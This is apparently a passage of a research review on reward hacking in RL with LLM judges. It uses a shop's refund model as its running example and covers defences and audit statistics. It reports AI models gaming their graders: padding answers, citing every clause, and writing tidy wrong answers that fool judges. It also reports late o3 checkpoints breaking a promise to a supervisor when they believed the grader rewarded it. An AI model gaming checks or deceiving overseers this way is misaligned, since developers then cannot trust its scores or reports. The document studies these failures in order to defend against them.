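A judge may have many weaknesses that a student never discovers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two conditions for exploitation into one number, which they call exposure:

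$$r_f = \hat p_f \cdot \beta_f$$

For a pattern $f$, $\hat p_f$ is the share of the student's answers that show it before RL, and $\beta_f$ is the judge's false-accept rate on it. Suppose 5% of the shop's answers promise to follow the rulebook, nearly all of them are wrong, and the judge passes 20% of the wrong ones. The exposure is then about 5% × 20% = 1%. A pattern that the judge passes 90% of the time but that appears in only one answer in a thousand has an exposure of 0.09%, so the promise is the more urgent problem.

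The researchers tested 14 patterns on seven judges that compared answers to math problems with reference answers. Their student, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, almost never produced the patterns on its own, so they first added them to its fine-tuning data at different rates. The student learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main RL runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-accept rate in only six.

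All 12 cases involved hard problems, which the student had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. Because GRPO gives rarer accepted answers more weight, an answer that fooled the checker counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. The shop's student would therefore be most likely to discover a loophole on requests where two clauses apply.

The three runs without added patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps, so the experiment is better evidence of which loophole a student uses first than of how often it finds one unaided. Exposure also did not predict later changes. In several runs, the student replaced its first pattern with one that the judge accepted more often.

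### Self-play with no reference

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model without reference answers. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and was trained to prefer those it accepted over those it rejected. Zhou suppressed the model's usual reasoning to keep its accuracy low, and used the true answers only to measure the result. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

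The student learned to fool the judge with shorter, tidier wrong answers that contained arithmetic mistakes, rather than with a particular phrase. These answers also fooled judges not used in training. A Gemma judge's false-accept rate rose from 76% to 92%, and a larger Qwen judge's rose from 57% to 77%. In a control run that used the true answers to choose the pairs, the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy did not widen, so the cause was training against the judge's verdicts.

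The possible damage depends on how often the student is wrong. If $a$ is its accuracy, $\beta$ the judge's false-accept rate and $\phi$ its false-reject rate, the pass rate exceeds accuracy by

$$(1-a)\beta - a\phi \;\le\; 1-a$$

With reasoning switched back on, the model's accuracy was about 84% and the gap was only 9 percentage points. Chance also affected the outcome. When Zhou repeated self-play with a Gemma student, only three of five runs produced the inflated pass rate.

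The student may learn to fool the judge on the shop's unmarked requests, although the judge has a rulebook to compare the answer with. The risk is greatest where the student is often wrong and a neat explanation can make the wrong clause sound right.

### Rubrics and padded reasons

Rubrics give the judge smaller questions to answer, but the student can exploit those too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three members of a stronger panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in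 medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

The medical model trained with the weak judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score the judge gave it kept rising. The judge's mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. It credited criteria with several parts when the answer met only some, inferred things the answer never stated, or accepted a related topic in place of a precise claim. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. Because both judges sometimes credited partly met criteria, the shop should split "grants the refund and asks the customer to confirm first" into two criteria.

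A better judge did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, so the model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

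A similar problem appeared in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), whose experiments are the closest to the shop's task. Models explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. The rules were a program, so the researchers could compute exactly which facts settled each decision. They trained 4-billion-parameter students with several flawed checkers and measured the true quality of the explanations on a scale from 0 to 1.

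One checker tested whether the facts cited in an explanation were enough to settle the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The student learned to cite almost everything, in one case giving eight facts when three were enough. The checker's score reached 0.94 while true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score raised true quality to 0.87. The damage recurred in all ten replication runs, but its size varied and it was statistically clear in only seven.

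A judge that checks only whether the student cited the fault clause would have the same weakness, because the student could pass by citing all 12 clauses every time. A checker that looked only at the decision failed for a different reason. The student's decisions were almost always right, so nearly every answer earned the same score, and the student learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. An LLM judge did no harm in these experiments, but it only identified which facts the explanation cited.

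### When false accepts do little damage

A checker can accept many wrong answers without teaching the student to fool it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared two groups of models trained with RL on programming tasks. One group was rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using about 105 extra tests per task. In the main experiment, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five runs per group, the more lenient original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the two groups' final scores on new tasks differed by only 0.2 points.

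Only about half of the programs counted as wrongly accepted were actually wrong. In the most common type of false accept, the audit found 55 different wrong programs and no sign of a deliberate trick. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. Training apparently favored mistakes the models already made and didn't teach a new strategy, though this was a small model trained for only 400 steps.

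A wrong program for one task usually has little in common with a wrong program for another. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested whether this matters. They trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplications and had the checker pass one wrong answer to each. They kept the number of false accepts the same and varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer.

Before training, 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one question, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 questions, the share after training averaged 16.0% over ten runs. It ranged from 2% to 56%, and half of the runs ended below the starting level. At a higher learning rate, the shared wrong answer became more common in every run.

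The explanation is that all the questions train the same weights. Each question that accepts a wrong answer makes the model more likely to give it elsewhere, and each question that rejects it makes the model less likely to. In a simplified version of the mathematics, the direction of this push depends on

$$u - \bar V$$

where $u$ is the share of questions that accept the wrong answer and $\bar V$ is the model's overall pass rate. A wrong answer that passes on few questions loses ground, while one that passes on most can gain it. When the researchers gave the model separate parameters for each question, the number of questions sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered.

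For the shop, a phrase that makes the judge more lenient on every request is therefore more dangerous than the same number of unrelated mistakes. If the model treats the cases as similar, having half-price refunds rejected on other requests may even make it slightly less likely to offer the £15 saucepan refund. Li and colleagues also found that two repairs to the checker that removed the same number of errors could lead to accuracies up to 38 points apart. The better repair removes mistakes that the model repeats across questions.

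### Filtering compared with RL

Fine-tuning on filtered answers does not avoid the problem. Suppose that on a hard request, 2% of the student's answers are correct, another 2% are wrong but fool the checker, and the checker rejects the rest. The checker's false-accept rate on this request is only about 2%, since it accepts 2 of every 98 wrong answers. But half of the answers it accepts are wrong, even before any RL.

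Zhou measured this effect on programming problems without any training. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each problem and judged them itself. With a single program per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. When the judge chose among all 16, the gap grew to 59 points, but the share of programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. A developer who trained on the chosen programs would be training mostly on programs that the judge had passed but that didn't work.

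RL adds repetition because it samples from the updated student after every step. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the student produced 76,800 answers over 300 steps, and a pattern usually took hold after a few hundred rewarded examples. The shop's loop pauses after sampling 8,000 answers, so staff can look for phrases that have suddenly become common. If the student collapsed onto one phrase, removing near-duplicates across questions would leave a single training example.

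The pause protects the shop only if somebody uses it to inspect the accepted answers for tricks, and the shop should do this before it moves from fine-tuning to RL. Several rounds of filtering can reinforce the same phrase, and fine-tuning can prepare a student to hack later. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of six models trained on data in which 1.2% of the examples contained cheating. Two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps of later RL, and their true performance collapsed.

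### Defences and their limits

A developer can harden a judge by training it on examples of the trick. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences, all marked as wrong answers, to a judge's 160,000 training examples. The new judge accepted about 0.1% of the empty responses and still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers, but the researchers did not use it to train a student. Gupta and Joshi report a study that trained students with a different hardened judge. Over ten runs, the average number of false accepts fell from 655 to 42, and hardening prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. But a new search still found short strings that the hardened judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

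Stronger judges help with rubrics, but several judges can share a weakness. Zhou trained a student against three judges from different families and required all of them to agree. By the end, all three accepted 73% of the student's wrong answers, up from 41%. A fourth judge not used in training also became easier to fool.

A much better defence was to make the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the student's. This cut a Qwen3-4B judge's false-accept rate from 72% to 1%, even though it could see the student's answer throughout. In a related version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the student's answer, and training with this version as the reward kept false accepts near zero. A judge that decides independently passes a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so

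$$\beta \le 1 - s$$

where $s$ is its accuracy on the questions that the student gets wrong. The defence therefore needs a judge that can do the task, and in Zhou's programming test it made a weak judge worse. The shop's judge could decide each request from the rulebook and then compare decisions, amounts and clauses. It would still pass the £15 refund if it also read the multi-buy clause that way.

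Periodic checks against the truth limit some kinds of damage. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on every tenth training step, the students that had levelled off too early mostly recovered. Preventing a collapse required the perfect checker on every second step, and the students usually still produced the trigger alongside correct reasoning. Each step with the perfect checker used true answers to new sums. The shop could only repeat its few marked requests, so the four uncovered clauses would remain unchecked.

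Testing the checker before training takes fewer resources. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two. The checker that ignored irrelevant facts chose the worse one 21% of the time, and the checker that looked only at decisions did no better than chance. Together with a short trial run, this test predicted which kind of failure each checker would cause. The shop could build similar pairs from its marked cases, for example by adding irrelevant clauses to a correct answer.

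Lyu and colleagues' exposure score needs no new human labels beyond questions with known answers, but it covers only patterns that someone has thought to test. To imitate a repair, they blocked one pattern by rule in four runs. In three, the student exploited the pattern with the next highest exposure, as predicted. The shop should therefore repeat the audit after each repair.

During training, the student's own probabilities can show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues had the student write answers with the rubric in view, then compared their likelihood with and without it:

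$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\ell(y_j \mid x_j) - \ell(y_j \mid C_j,\, x_j)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, $x_j$ is a question, $C_j$ is its rubric and $y_j$ is the answer. A value near zero means that the student answers much the same way whether or not it sees the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger panel's score. If the rulebook replaced the rubric, the measure would show how well context distillation is working, but a student that misreads a clause could still score well.

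There is still little evidence on these defences. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during RL, each on a single task or a few models.

### Learning to please the grader

Fixing individual loopholes may not be enough if the student learns to work out what its grader rewards and then does that. As long as the grader rewards following the rules, such a student behaves just like one that follows them for their own sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

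Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a programming task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

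The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A similar trend appeared in 14 coding tests of invented preferences on matters such as quotation mark style. Later versions sided more with the grader, while their response to disagreements between other parties changed comparatively little. The trend varied from test to test.

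Training a model to cheat also strengthened this tendency. On the same kind of test, beliefs about the grader shifted gpt-oss-120b's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and that of a version trained to cheat on programming tests by 86 points.

These models were unfinished, and the shop's short fine-tuning loop is very different from OpenAI's RL run. But if the shop later used RL at scale, its student might apply the fault clause only because it predicted that the judge would reward it. A more accurate judge would not reveal this, because the student would answer correctly whenever it predicted that judge would score its answers.

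## Can answers that pass every check still teach the wrong thing?

Suppose the shop's staff read every accepted answer and remove all the wrong ones, including the £15 refund for the saucepan. The student then trains only on correct answers, but it can still learn something the shop does not want. Whether an answer passes usually depends on a small part of it, such as the final decision, but fine-tuning trains the student to copy the whole answer, including reasoning and asides that nobody checked.

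That unchecked text depends on what was in the prompt when the model wrote it. Context distillation uses this by removing the rulebook before training. But anything else the developer removes with it, such as a hint or an instruction, can also leave traces in the text, and the student then learns to write as if it were still there.

### Two invented rules for a battery

Xu (2026), in *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides*, tested this with two rules about a fictional battery. The first gives the voltage $v$ across one layer of the battery after a constant current $I$ has flowed for a time $h$:

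$$v = r\,v_{\text{start}} + (1-r)\,gI, \qquad r = (1+h/\tau)^{-2}$$

Here $v_{\text{start}}$ is the voltage at the beginning, and $g$ and $\tau$ are constants. The second rule gives the charge the battery can deliver at a given current:

$$Q_{\text{use}} = Q_{\text{nom}}\left(1 - k\sqrt{I/I_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

A higher current reduces the battery's usable charge, $Q_{\text{use}}$. Running a current $I$ for a time $h$ lowers the battery's charge level by $Ih/Q_{\text{use}}$. Both rules resemble textbook battery models but give different results. For example, the simplest textbook model has a constant capacity.

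In one test question of the type used for practice, the battery has a nominal capacity of 15 ampere-hours, with $k = 1/6$ and $I_{\text{ref}} = 4$ amperes. It starts 80% full and delivers 16 amperes for 15 minutes. The usable charge is 15 × (1 − 2/6) = 10 ampere-hours, and the battery delivers 4 of them, so it ends 40% full. A harder type of question, which never appeared in practice, has two currents in a row, so the model must apply the rule twice and start the second calculation from the result of the first.

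MiniCPM5-2B, a small reasoning model, answered 128 practice questions in two settings. In one, its prompt contained a sheet with the rules. In the other, the prompt also contained a program's worked solution to the question. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted an answer if its final result agreed with the program's. Nearly all the answers passed in both settings. Xu then trained separate copies of the model on the two sets of accepted answers. Neither the training prompts nor the test prompts contained the sheet or the solutions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on questions with values that had not appeared in practice.

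| Type of question | Untrained | Trained on answers written from the rule sheet | Trained on answers written with a worked solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a rule once (practised) | 0.0 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Work back from a result to a constant | 2.1 | 62.5 | 47.9 |
| Use a rule twice in sequence | 2.1 | 58.3 | 23.6 |

A developer who tested only the practised type would have preferred the worked solutions because they made the answers shorter. With them, the model generated 42% fewer tokens per accepted answer, and training took 28% less time.

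Both trained models did much worse than the untrained model with the sheet in its prompt, which solved 98.3% of the questions with new values. This is another reason for the shop to keep its one-page rulebook in the prompt.

### Longer training and a second sample

Answers written with a worked solution contain less text, so the model trained on them had less to learn from. To compensate, Xu trained it for ten passes through the data instead of six. Xu also had the original model write both sets of answers again, in case the first sample was unusual. These tests used other new questions, with values that did appear in practice. The gap on these questions was initially 24.3 percentage points, compared with 34.7 in the table above. The figures below are for using a rule twice.

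| Sample of training answers | Rule sheet, six passes | Worked solution, six passes | Worked solution, ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 59.0 | 34.7 | 42.7 |
| Second | 45.8 | 31.2 | 39.6 |

Longer training narrowed the gap to 16.3 points in the first sample and 6.2 in the second. The second figure is too small to distinguish from zero, and it failed the test Xu had set in advance. The amount of training therefore explains part of the gap, and the size of the rest is uncertain. In an earlier study by Xu, on battery questions with familiar rules, the gap shrank to 10.4 points after longer training and also failed its test. All these results come from one small model, although the rule-sheet answers did better in each of the five pairs of six-pass runs on these questions.

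Xu suggests how two students can be equally good at practised questions but not at others. Suppose a student reaches its answers by two routes. A general route applies the rule to any question, and a narrow one works only on questions set out like those in practice. Their strengths are $u = \alpha\theta_1$ and $v = \beta\theta_2$, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are trained parameters and the training text determines $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Training minimises

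$$L = \tfrac12(u + v - 1)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2\right)$$

where the second term keeps the parameters small. If both parameters start at zero, then throughout training

$$\frac{v}{u} = \frac{\beta^2}{\alpha^2}$$

The squares arise because $\alpha$ affects both how fast $\theta_1$ grows and how much it contributes. One student might reach $u = 0.6$ and $v = 0.3$, and another $u = 0.3$ and $v = 0.6$. Both have a total of 0.9 on practised questions, but the first is twice as strong where only the general route works. Further training strengthens both routes without changing their ratio.

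Before testing the new values, Xu recorded what different versions of this account predicted. The version in which the narrow route depends on the question's layout rather than on memorised values turned out to be right. The account also implies that longer training should not close the gap between students that do equally well on practised questions. The second sample did not confirm this, so the account remains tentative.

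### What the battery students picked up

When the prompt included a worked solution, 81% to 96% of the answers mentioned it, depending on the rule, and nearly half noted that a result matched it. After training on these answers, the student referred to a worked solution or a sheet in the reasoning of 76% to 85% of its answers, although its own prompt contained neither. These references show that the student had copied text that made sense only with the original prompt, but Xu did not establish that they caused the mistakes.

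When a question involved two currents, both students often went back to the textbook model. About 40% of their answers used a constant capacity, though both applied the invented rule in 89% of their answers to the type of question they had practised. The shop's student might similarly follow the rulebook for simple returns but fall back on ordinary retail practice for the sale kettle, where two clauses apply.

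Two other results concern the better student, the one trained on rule-sheet answers. The first comes from 12 questions about a battery layer whose rule was never given, so the correct response was that the answer cannot be determined. The untrained model gave that response to 4 of the 12 questions, and the trained model gave it to none. A shop's student might likewise learn to apply some clause to every request, including requests the page does not cover.

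The second is that the student could use the rules but did not state them. When Xu asked for the rules directly, none of the nine answers contained either formula. Asking a trained student to state each clause may therefore be a poor way for staff to learn what it does. The model that Pres and colleagues trained described its refusals well, but they had trained it to do that.

### Writing towards a known answer

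Worked solutions can also weaken a skill the model already has. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve 935 mathematics problems in two ways. It either saw only the problem, or also saw the correct answer and was asked to write reasoning that led to it. The researchers used a program to keep only solutions with the correct final answer, then trained a copy of the model on each of the two sets.

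On the competition problems in MATH-500, the copy trained on ordinary solutions scored 95.1%, about the same as before training, while the other copy scored 78.9%. On the harder AIME problems, they scored 71.7% and 44.4%, respectively. Training on programs written with a reference solution in view also lowered scores on programming tests by about 9 points, even though all those programs had passed their tests.

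When Lee and colleagues cut the ordinary solutions to the length of the others, the trained model still scored 95.0%, so length was not the cause. The instruction mattered much more than seeing the answer. With the answer still in view, an instruction to derive the result before stating it raised the score from 78.9% to 90.7%. Two more neutral instructions raised it to 93.7% and 94.3%.

Much of the damage came from a small part of the text. In 438 of the 935 solutions, the answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning. Training on these alone gave a score of 64.2%, compared with 94.0% for ordinary solutions to the same problems. When the researchers deleted the line where the answer first appeared, typically about 1.4% of a solution, and trained again, the score rose to 88.8%. A program that compares final answers gives the same result with or without that line.

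This problem affects the hints in STaR, where Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer to problems it had got wrong. When Lee and colleagues used the answer only for failed problems, the score still fell by 4.0 points.

Showing a model a full solution while it writes its own training answers may do more harm than showing it only the answer. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an older 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 800 of its own correct answers. The model scored 92.2% on MATH-500 before training, 90.9% after training on answers it had written unaided, and 65.5% after training on answers it had written with a full solution in view. The prompt that came with the solutions asked only for a correct answer to the question.

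Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to missing expressions of doubt. On 100 problems, the model used words such as "wait" and "perhaps" 182.5 times per answer when it worked unaided, and 8.8 times with a full solution in view. A model that can see the solution has little reason to doubt its next step, so a student trained on its answers gets little practice in noticing mistakes, which it needs to do when no solution is there. But the guided answers were also about a sixth as long. Xu's answers had the same problem, because length and words of doubt rose together too closely to be separated.

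Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice tests, which need little step-by-step reasoning. Choosing between a refund, an exchange and a refusal is a little like a multiple-choice question, so the shop may lose less than these figures suggest. But working out the £10 for the saucepan takes several steps, as does choosing between conflicting clauses.

The shop can avoid most of the risk by having the student answer the marked requests from the rulebook alone, then comparing its answers with the staff's decisions. If all eight attempts at a request fail and the developer decides to show the student the decision, the prompt should ask the student to work through the clauses first. Rewriting needs similar care, because a strong model that is shown the relevant clause when it rewrites an answer does not have to find that clause, and finding it may be what the student most needs to learn.

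### Correct programs, with thoughts of cheating

A prompt can also contain a bad instruction. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating that case specially and returning the wrong result for it, which the researchers counted as a hack. When they added an instruction to pass the tests even if this took special treatment, the model produced hacks 28% of the time.

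The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, used an LLM judge to identify the hacks, and kept one answer that was not a hack, if there was one. They also read many of the answers and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, which left 146 honest answers. They trained one copy of the model on these with the instruction still in the prompt and another with it removed, then tested both on new problems of the same kind.

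The copy trained with the instruction produced fewer hacks than before. The copy trained without it produced more hacks than the original model, even though it had trained only on honest programs. It hacked almost as often as a model trained only on hacks. One reader pointed out that this comparison is uneven, because the model trained on hacks had the instruction in its training prompts and so may have learned to hack only when told to.

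The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the programs. In one of the 146 answers, the model had to write a program that finds the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expected 20 from 10, 20 and 0. In its reasoning, the model noted the error, considered a workaround to pass the test, and then settled on the correct program. A judge that looks for hacks in the code passes this answer. Training on it without the instruction teaches the student to think about workarounds when nobody has mentioned them.

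A reader asked how many of the answers contained such reasoning, since the result would be much less surprising if they all did. The researchers sampled ten and found two as suspicious as their published examples, one borderline and seven innocent. They then had an LLM judge check the whole set. Half of the answers mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. These shares are large enough to explain the result without a hidden signal in innocent text. Filtering the answers by their reasoning could have removed many of them, but the researchers had not tested whether that would prevent the hacking. They also had not trained on the programs alone, which would show whether the reasoning was responsible.

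Another objection was that filtering changes the mix of training problems. If the model nearly always hacks a problem, no honest answer is left after filtering and the problem drops out of training, but similar problems remain in the test. The researchers replied that with ten attempts they could often find an honest answer even to problems the model tended to hack.

They also trained other models on the same 146 answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before the training. In every model, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it. The same filtered dataset can therefore reduce hacking in a model that hacks often and increase it in one that hacks less. The researchers tested this effect only on this kind of programming problem, and they thought it was almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

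Suppose the shop's prompt tells the student to protect the shop's customer ratings, and staff keep only answers that follow the rulebook. In some of those answers, the student may consider giving a refund to get a good review before correctly refusing it. If the developer trains the student on these answers without the instruction, it may start to weigh reviews without being asked. A good instruction can carry over in the same way, as it did for Kutasov and colleagues. Their judge-filtered transcripts helped little until they changed the instruction used to produce them. The shop should review the prompts that produced its training data as well as the answers.

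Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### More checking, fewer levels

A developer may instead select answers for a good habit, such as checking a rule before relying on it. Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, tried this on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Their model, a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, played by writing short programs. Some of these stated a rule of the game as a function that predicts what an action will do. The model could check the rule by comparing the function's predictions with the record of earlier moves, but seldom did.

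The researchers gave the model feedback on its replies in 58 games and asked it to rewrite some of them to include checks. A filter kept 736 of the 832 rewrites. The researchers then removed the feedback from the prompts, trained the model on the 736 rewrites, and compared it with the original on 30 other games, with the same time limit.

| Result on 30 new games | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
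| Replies that stated a rule | 68 | 678 |
| Of these, replies that checked it against the record | 12 (18%) | 559 (82%) |
| Median length of a reply, in tokens | 378 | 1,370 |
| Levels completed | 141 | 55 |
| Games won | 22 | 7 |

The training clearly succeeded by the measure it targeted, but the model completed fewer than half as many levels. Aioanei and colleagues caution that the extra checking may not have caused the decline, because the replies also became much longer, the model stated ten times as many rules, and other behaviour changed too. Each model also played each game only once. They do identify one flaw in the data, which is that every training example contained a check, so the model had no examples to teach it when a check is worth the time.

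The training also had little effect on a more demanding habit. After a surprising result, a good player compares it with what they expected and works out which explanation fits. The original model did this in 4 of 75 replies to a surprise (5%) and the trained model in 42 of 597 (7%). Training increased the form of checking that a program could easily recognise much more.

Telling a model to check its work does not help much if the model can't identify what to look for. In a separate experiment, Aioanei and colleagues returned the untrained model to five points where it had misread evidence it already had. When given general advice to check its work, it took the same next step as a successful player in 18 of 80 replies, which was no better than without the advice. When given a note stating the fact it had missed, it did so in 54 of 80.

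The shop could make the same mistake by accepting only answers that compare the request with all 12 clauses. Every such answer might be correct, and the comparison would help with a faulty kettle from the sale. But the student would also learn to go through all 12 clauses for an unused toaster returned after ten days, and it might recite them without identifying which one matters. The training data should include short answers to easy requests, and the tests should measure how many decisions are correct and how long they take, not how many clauses an answer mentions.

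## How many references does it take to know whether the loop works?

The shop can use its 60 marked cases for three jobs. They can help build the checker, for example as worked examples in the judge's prompt or as training data for a classifier. They can also be used to set the checker's threshold, such as the score an answer needs to pass. Finally, the shop can audit the result by comparing the student's answers and the checker's verdicts with the staff's decisions. Using all 60 cases for all three jobs would make the audit results look better than they should.

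### Why one case should do only one job

If the judge's prompt contains the staff's decision about a broken toaster, the judge will probably reject a wrong answer about that toaster. This doesn't show that it would reject a wrong answer to a new request. In an audit, the judge's prompt should therefore leave out the reference for the case being tested, as it does for the 1,000 unmarked requests. The student must not have trained on that case either.

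Using the audit cases to set a threshold or choose a prompt causes a different leak, because the choice favours whichever version was lucky. Suppose the audit cases include six wrong answers, and the shop tries ten versions of the judge's prompt, each of which passes 30% of wrong answers in the long run. Each version has a 12% chance of rejecting all six. If the versions make independent errors, there is a 71% chance that at least one of them rejects all six, and the shop would choose that version and report that it passes no wrong answers. Similar prompts make similar mistakes, so the real chance would be lower, but the chosen version's score would still be too good.

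Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse. They fix a shortlist of candidates, then repeatedly split a separate pool of cases, using one part to choose a candidate and the other to score it. The shop could similarly divide its 60 cases into three groups of 20, build a checker with two groups, audit it with the third, and rotate so that every case is used in an audit. But the average audit result would describe the shop's way of building checkers more than any one finished checker, and rotation can't remove the bias from cases that staff have already read while writing the prompt.

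Choosing among more options also takes more cases. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, divide human labels into separate blocks for proposing panels of judges, fitting them, choosing between them and testing the choice. With $C$ options and $n$ cases to choose with, the possible loss from a bad choice grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log C}{n}}$$

Going from 2 options to 16 doubles this, and the shop would need four times as many cases to make up for it. Zhu and colleagues also found that in 16 of 20 comparisons, simple ways of combining seven judges' verdicts, such as a weighted sum, beat a table with an entry for every pattern of verdicts. The difference was clear in 11 of those 16. Seven pass-or-fail verdicts have 128 possible patterns, more than twice the number of cases the shop has.

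So the shop should tune as little as possible. A strong judge that reads the rulebook and answers yes or no needs few examples and no threshold, which leaves most of the marked cases for the audit.

### What six wrong answers can show

Suppose the shop sets aside 20 cases, and the student gets 30% of them wrong. The audit then contains 14 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, and the checker rejects all 6. If the checker's true false-accept rate is $u$, the chance that it rejects all of $n$ wrong answers is $(1-u)^n$. The upper 95% confidence bound is the value of $u$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

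$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Audit cases | Wrong answers | Upper bound on the false-accept rate if the checker rejects them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 39% |
| 60 | 18 | 15% |
| 200 | 60 | 5% |

A checker with a perfect score on 20 cases could therefore still pass more than a third of wrong answers. If it passes one of the six wrong answers, the bound rises to 58%. If it passes none of $n$ wrong answers, $3/n$ is a good approximation of the bound once $n$ is above about 30.

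The audit measures the false-accept rate less precisely as the student improves. A student that gets 10% wrong produces only 2 wrong answers in 20 cases, so the upper bound on that rate is 78% even if the checker rejects both. The shop would need 600 cases to collect 60 wrong answers. But it can also bound the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which matters more for training. If the checker accepts the 18 correct answers and rejects the 2 wrong ones, the same formula with $n = 18$ gives an upper bound of 15%.

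The shop also wants to know the student's accuracy. If the student is right 70% of the time, counting correct answers gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points with 20 cases and 6 points with 200. The checker's verdicts on the 1,000 unmarked requests might narrow this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the share of answers that pass, $p$, for the checker's false-accept rate $\beta$ and false-reject rate $\phi$:

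$$a = \frac{p - \beta}{1 - \beta - \phi}$$

Here $a$ is the student's accuracy. Their main example happens to have the same error rates as the shop's cheaper checker, 30% and 10%. That checker passes 72% of answers when the student's accuracy is 70%, and 84% when it is 90%. The uncorrected pass rate overstates accuracy when accuracy is below 75% and understates it when accuracy is above 75%.

The correction is exact only if the shop knows the two error rates, but the shop has to estimate them from marked cases. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 marked answers produce a confidence interval less than 10 points wide. But in that example only 30% of answers pass, which means the student is almost never right. For the shop's student, with 200 marked cases and 1,000 unmarked ones, their variance formula implies a margin of about 9 points, which is worse than the 6 points from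 counting.

Another method, PPI++, starts from the count on marked cases and adjusts it by part of the difference between the checker's pass rates on the unmarked and marked cases. This would reduce the margin to about 5 points. The checker's verdicts therefore add a little precision but are a poor substitute for marked cases.

### Why eight answers are not eight cases

The student could answer each of the 20 audit cases eight times. That gives 160 answers, 48 of them wrong, and if the checker rejects all 48, the formula seems to give a bound of 6%. But answers to the same request are similar, so the checker tends to get them all right or all wrong. In the saucepan example, all eight answers offered £15, so a checker that passes one will pass the other seven.

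Survey statisticians handle this with a design effect. If the errors on $k$ answers to the same question have correlation $\rho$, the answers are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, estimated this correlation from 24,998 groups of eight answers that a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave to mathematics problems. It was 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.56. The denominator is then 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.71, so eight answers are worth about 1.7. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.53, or 1.9.

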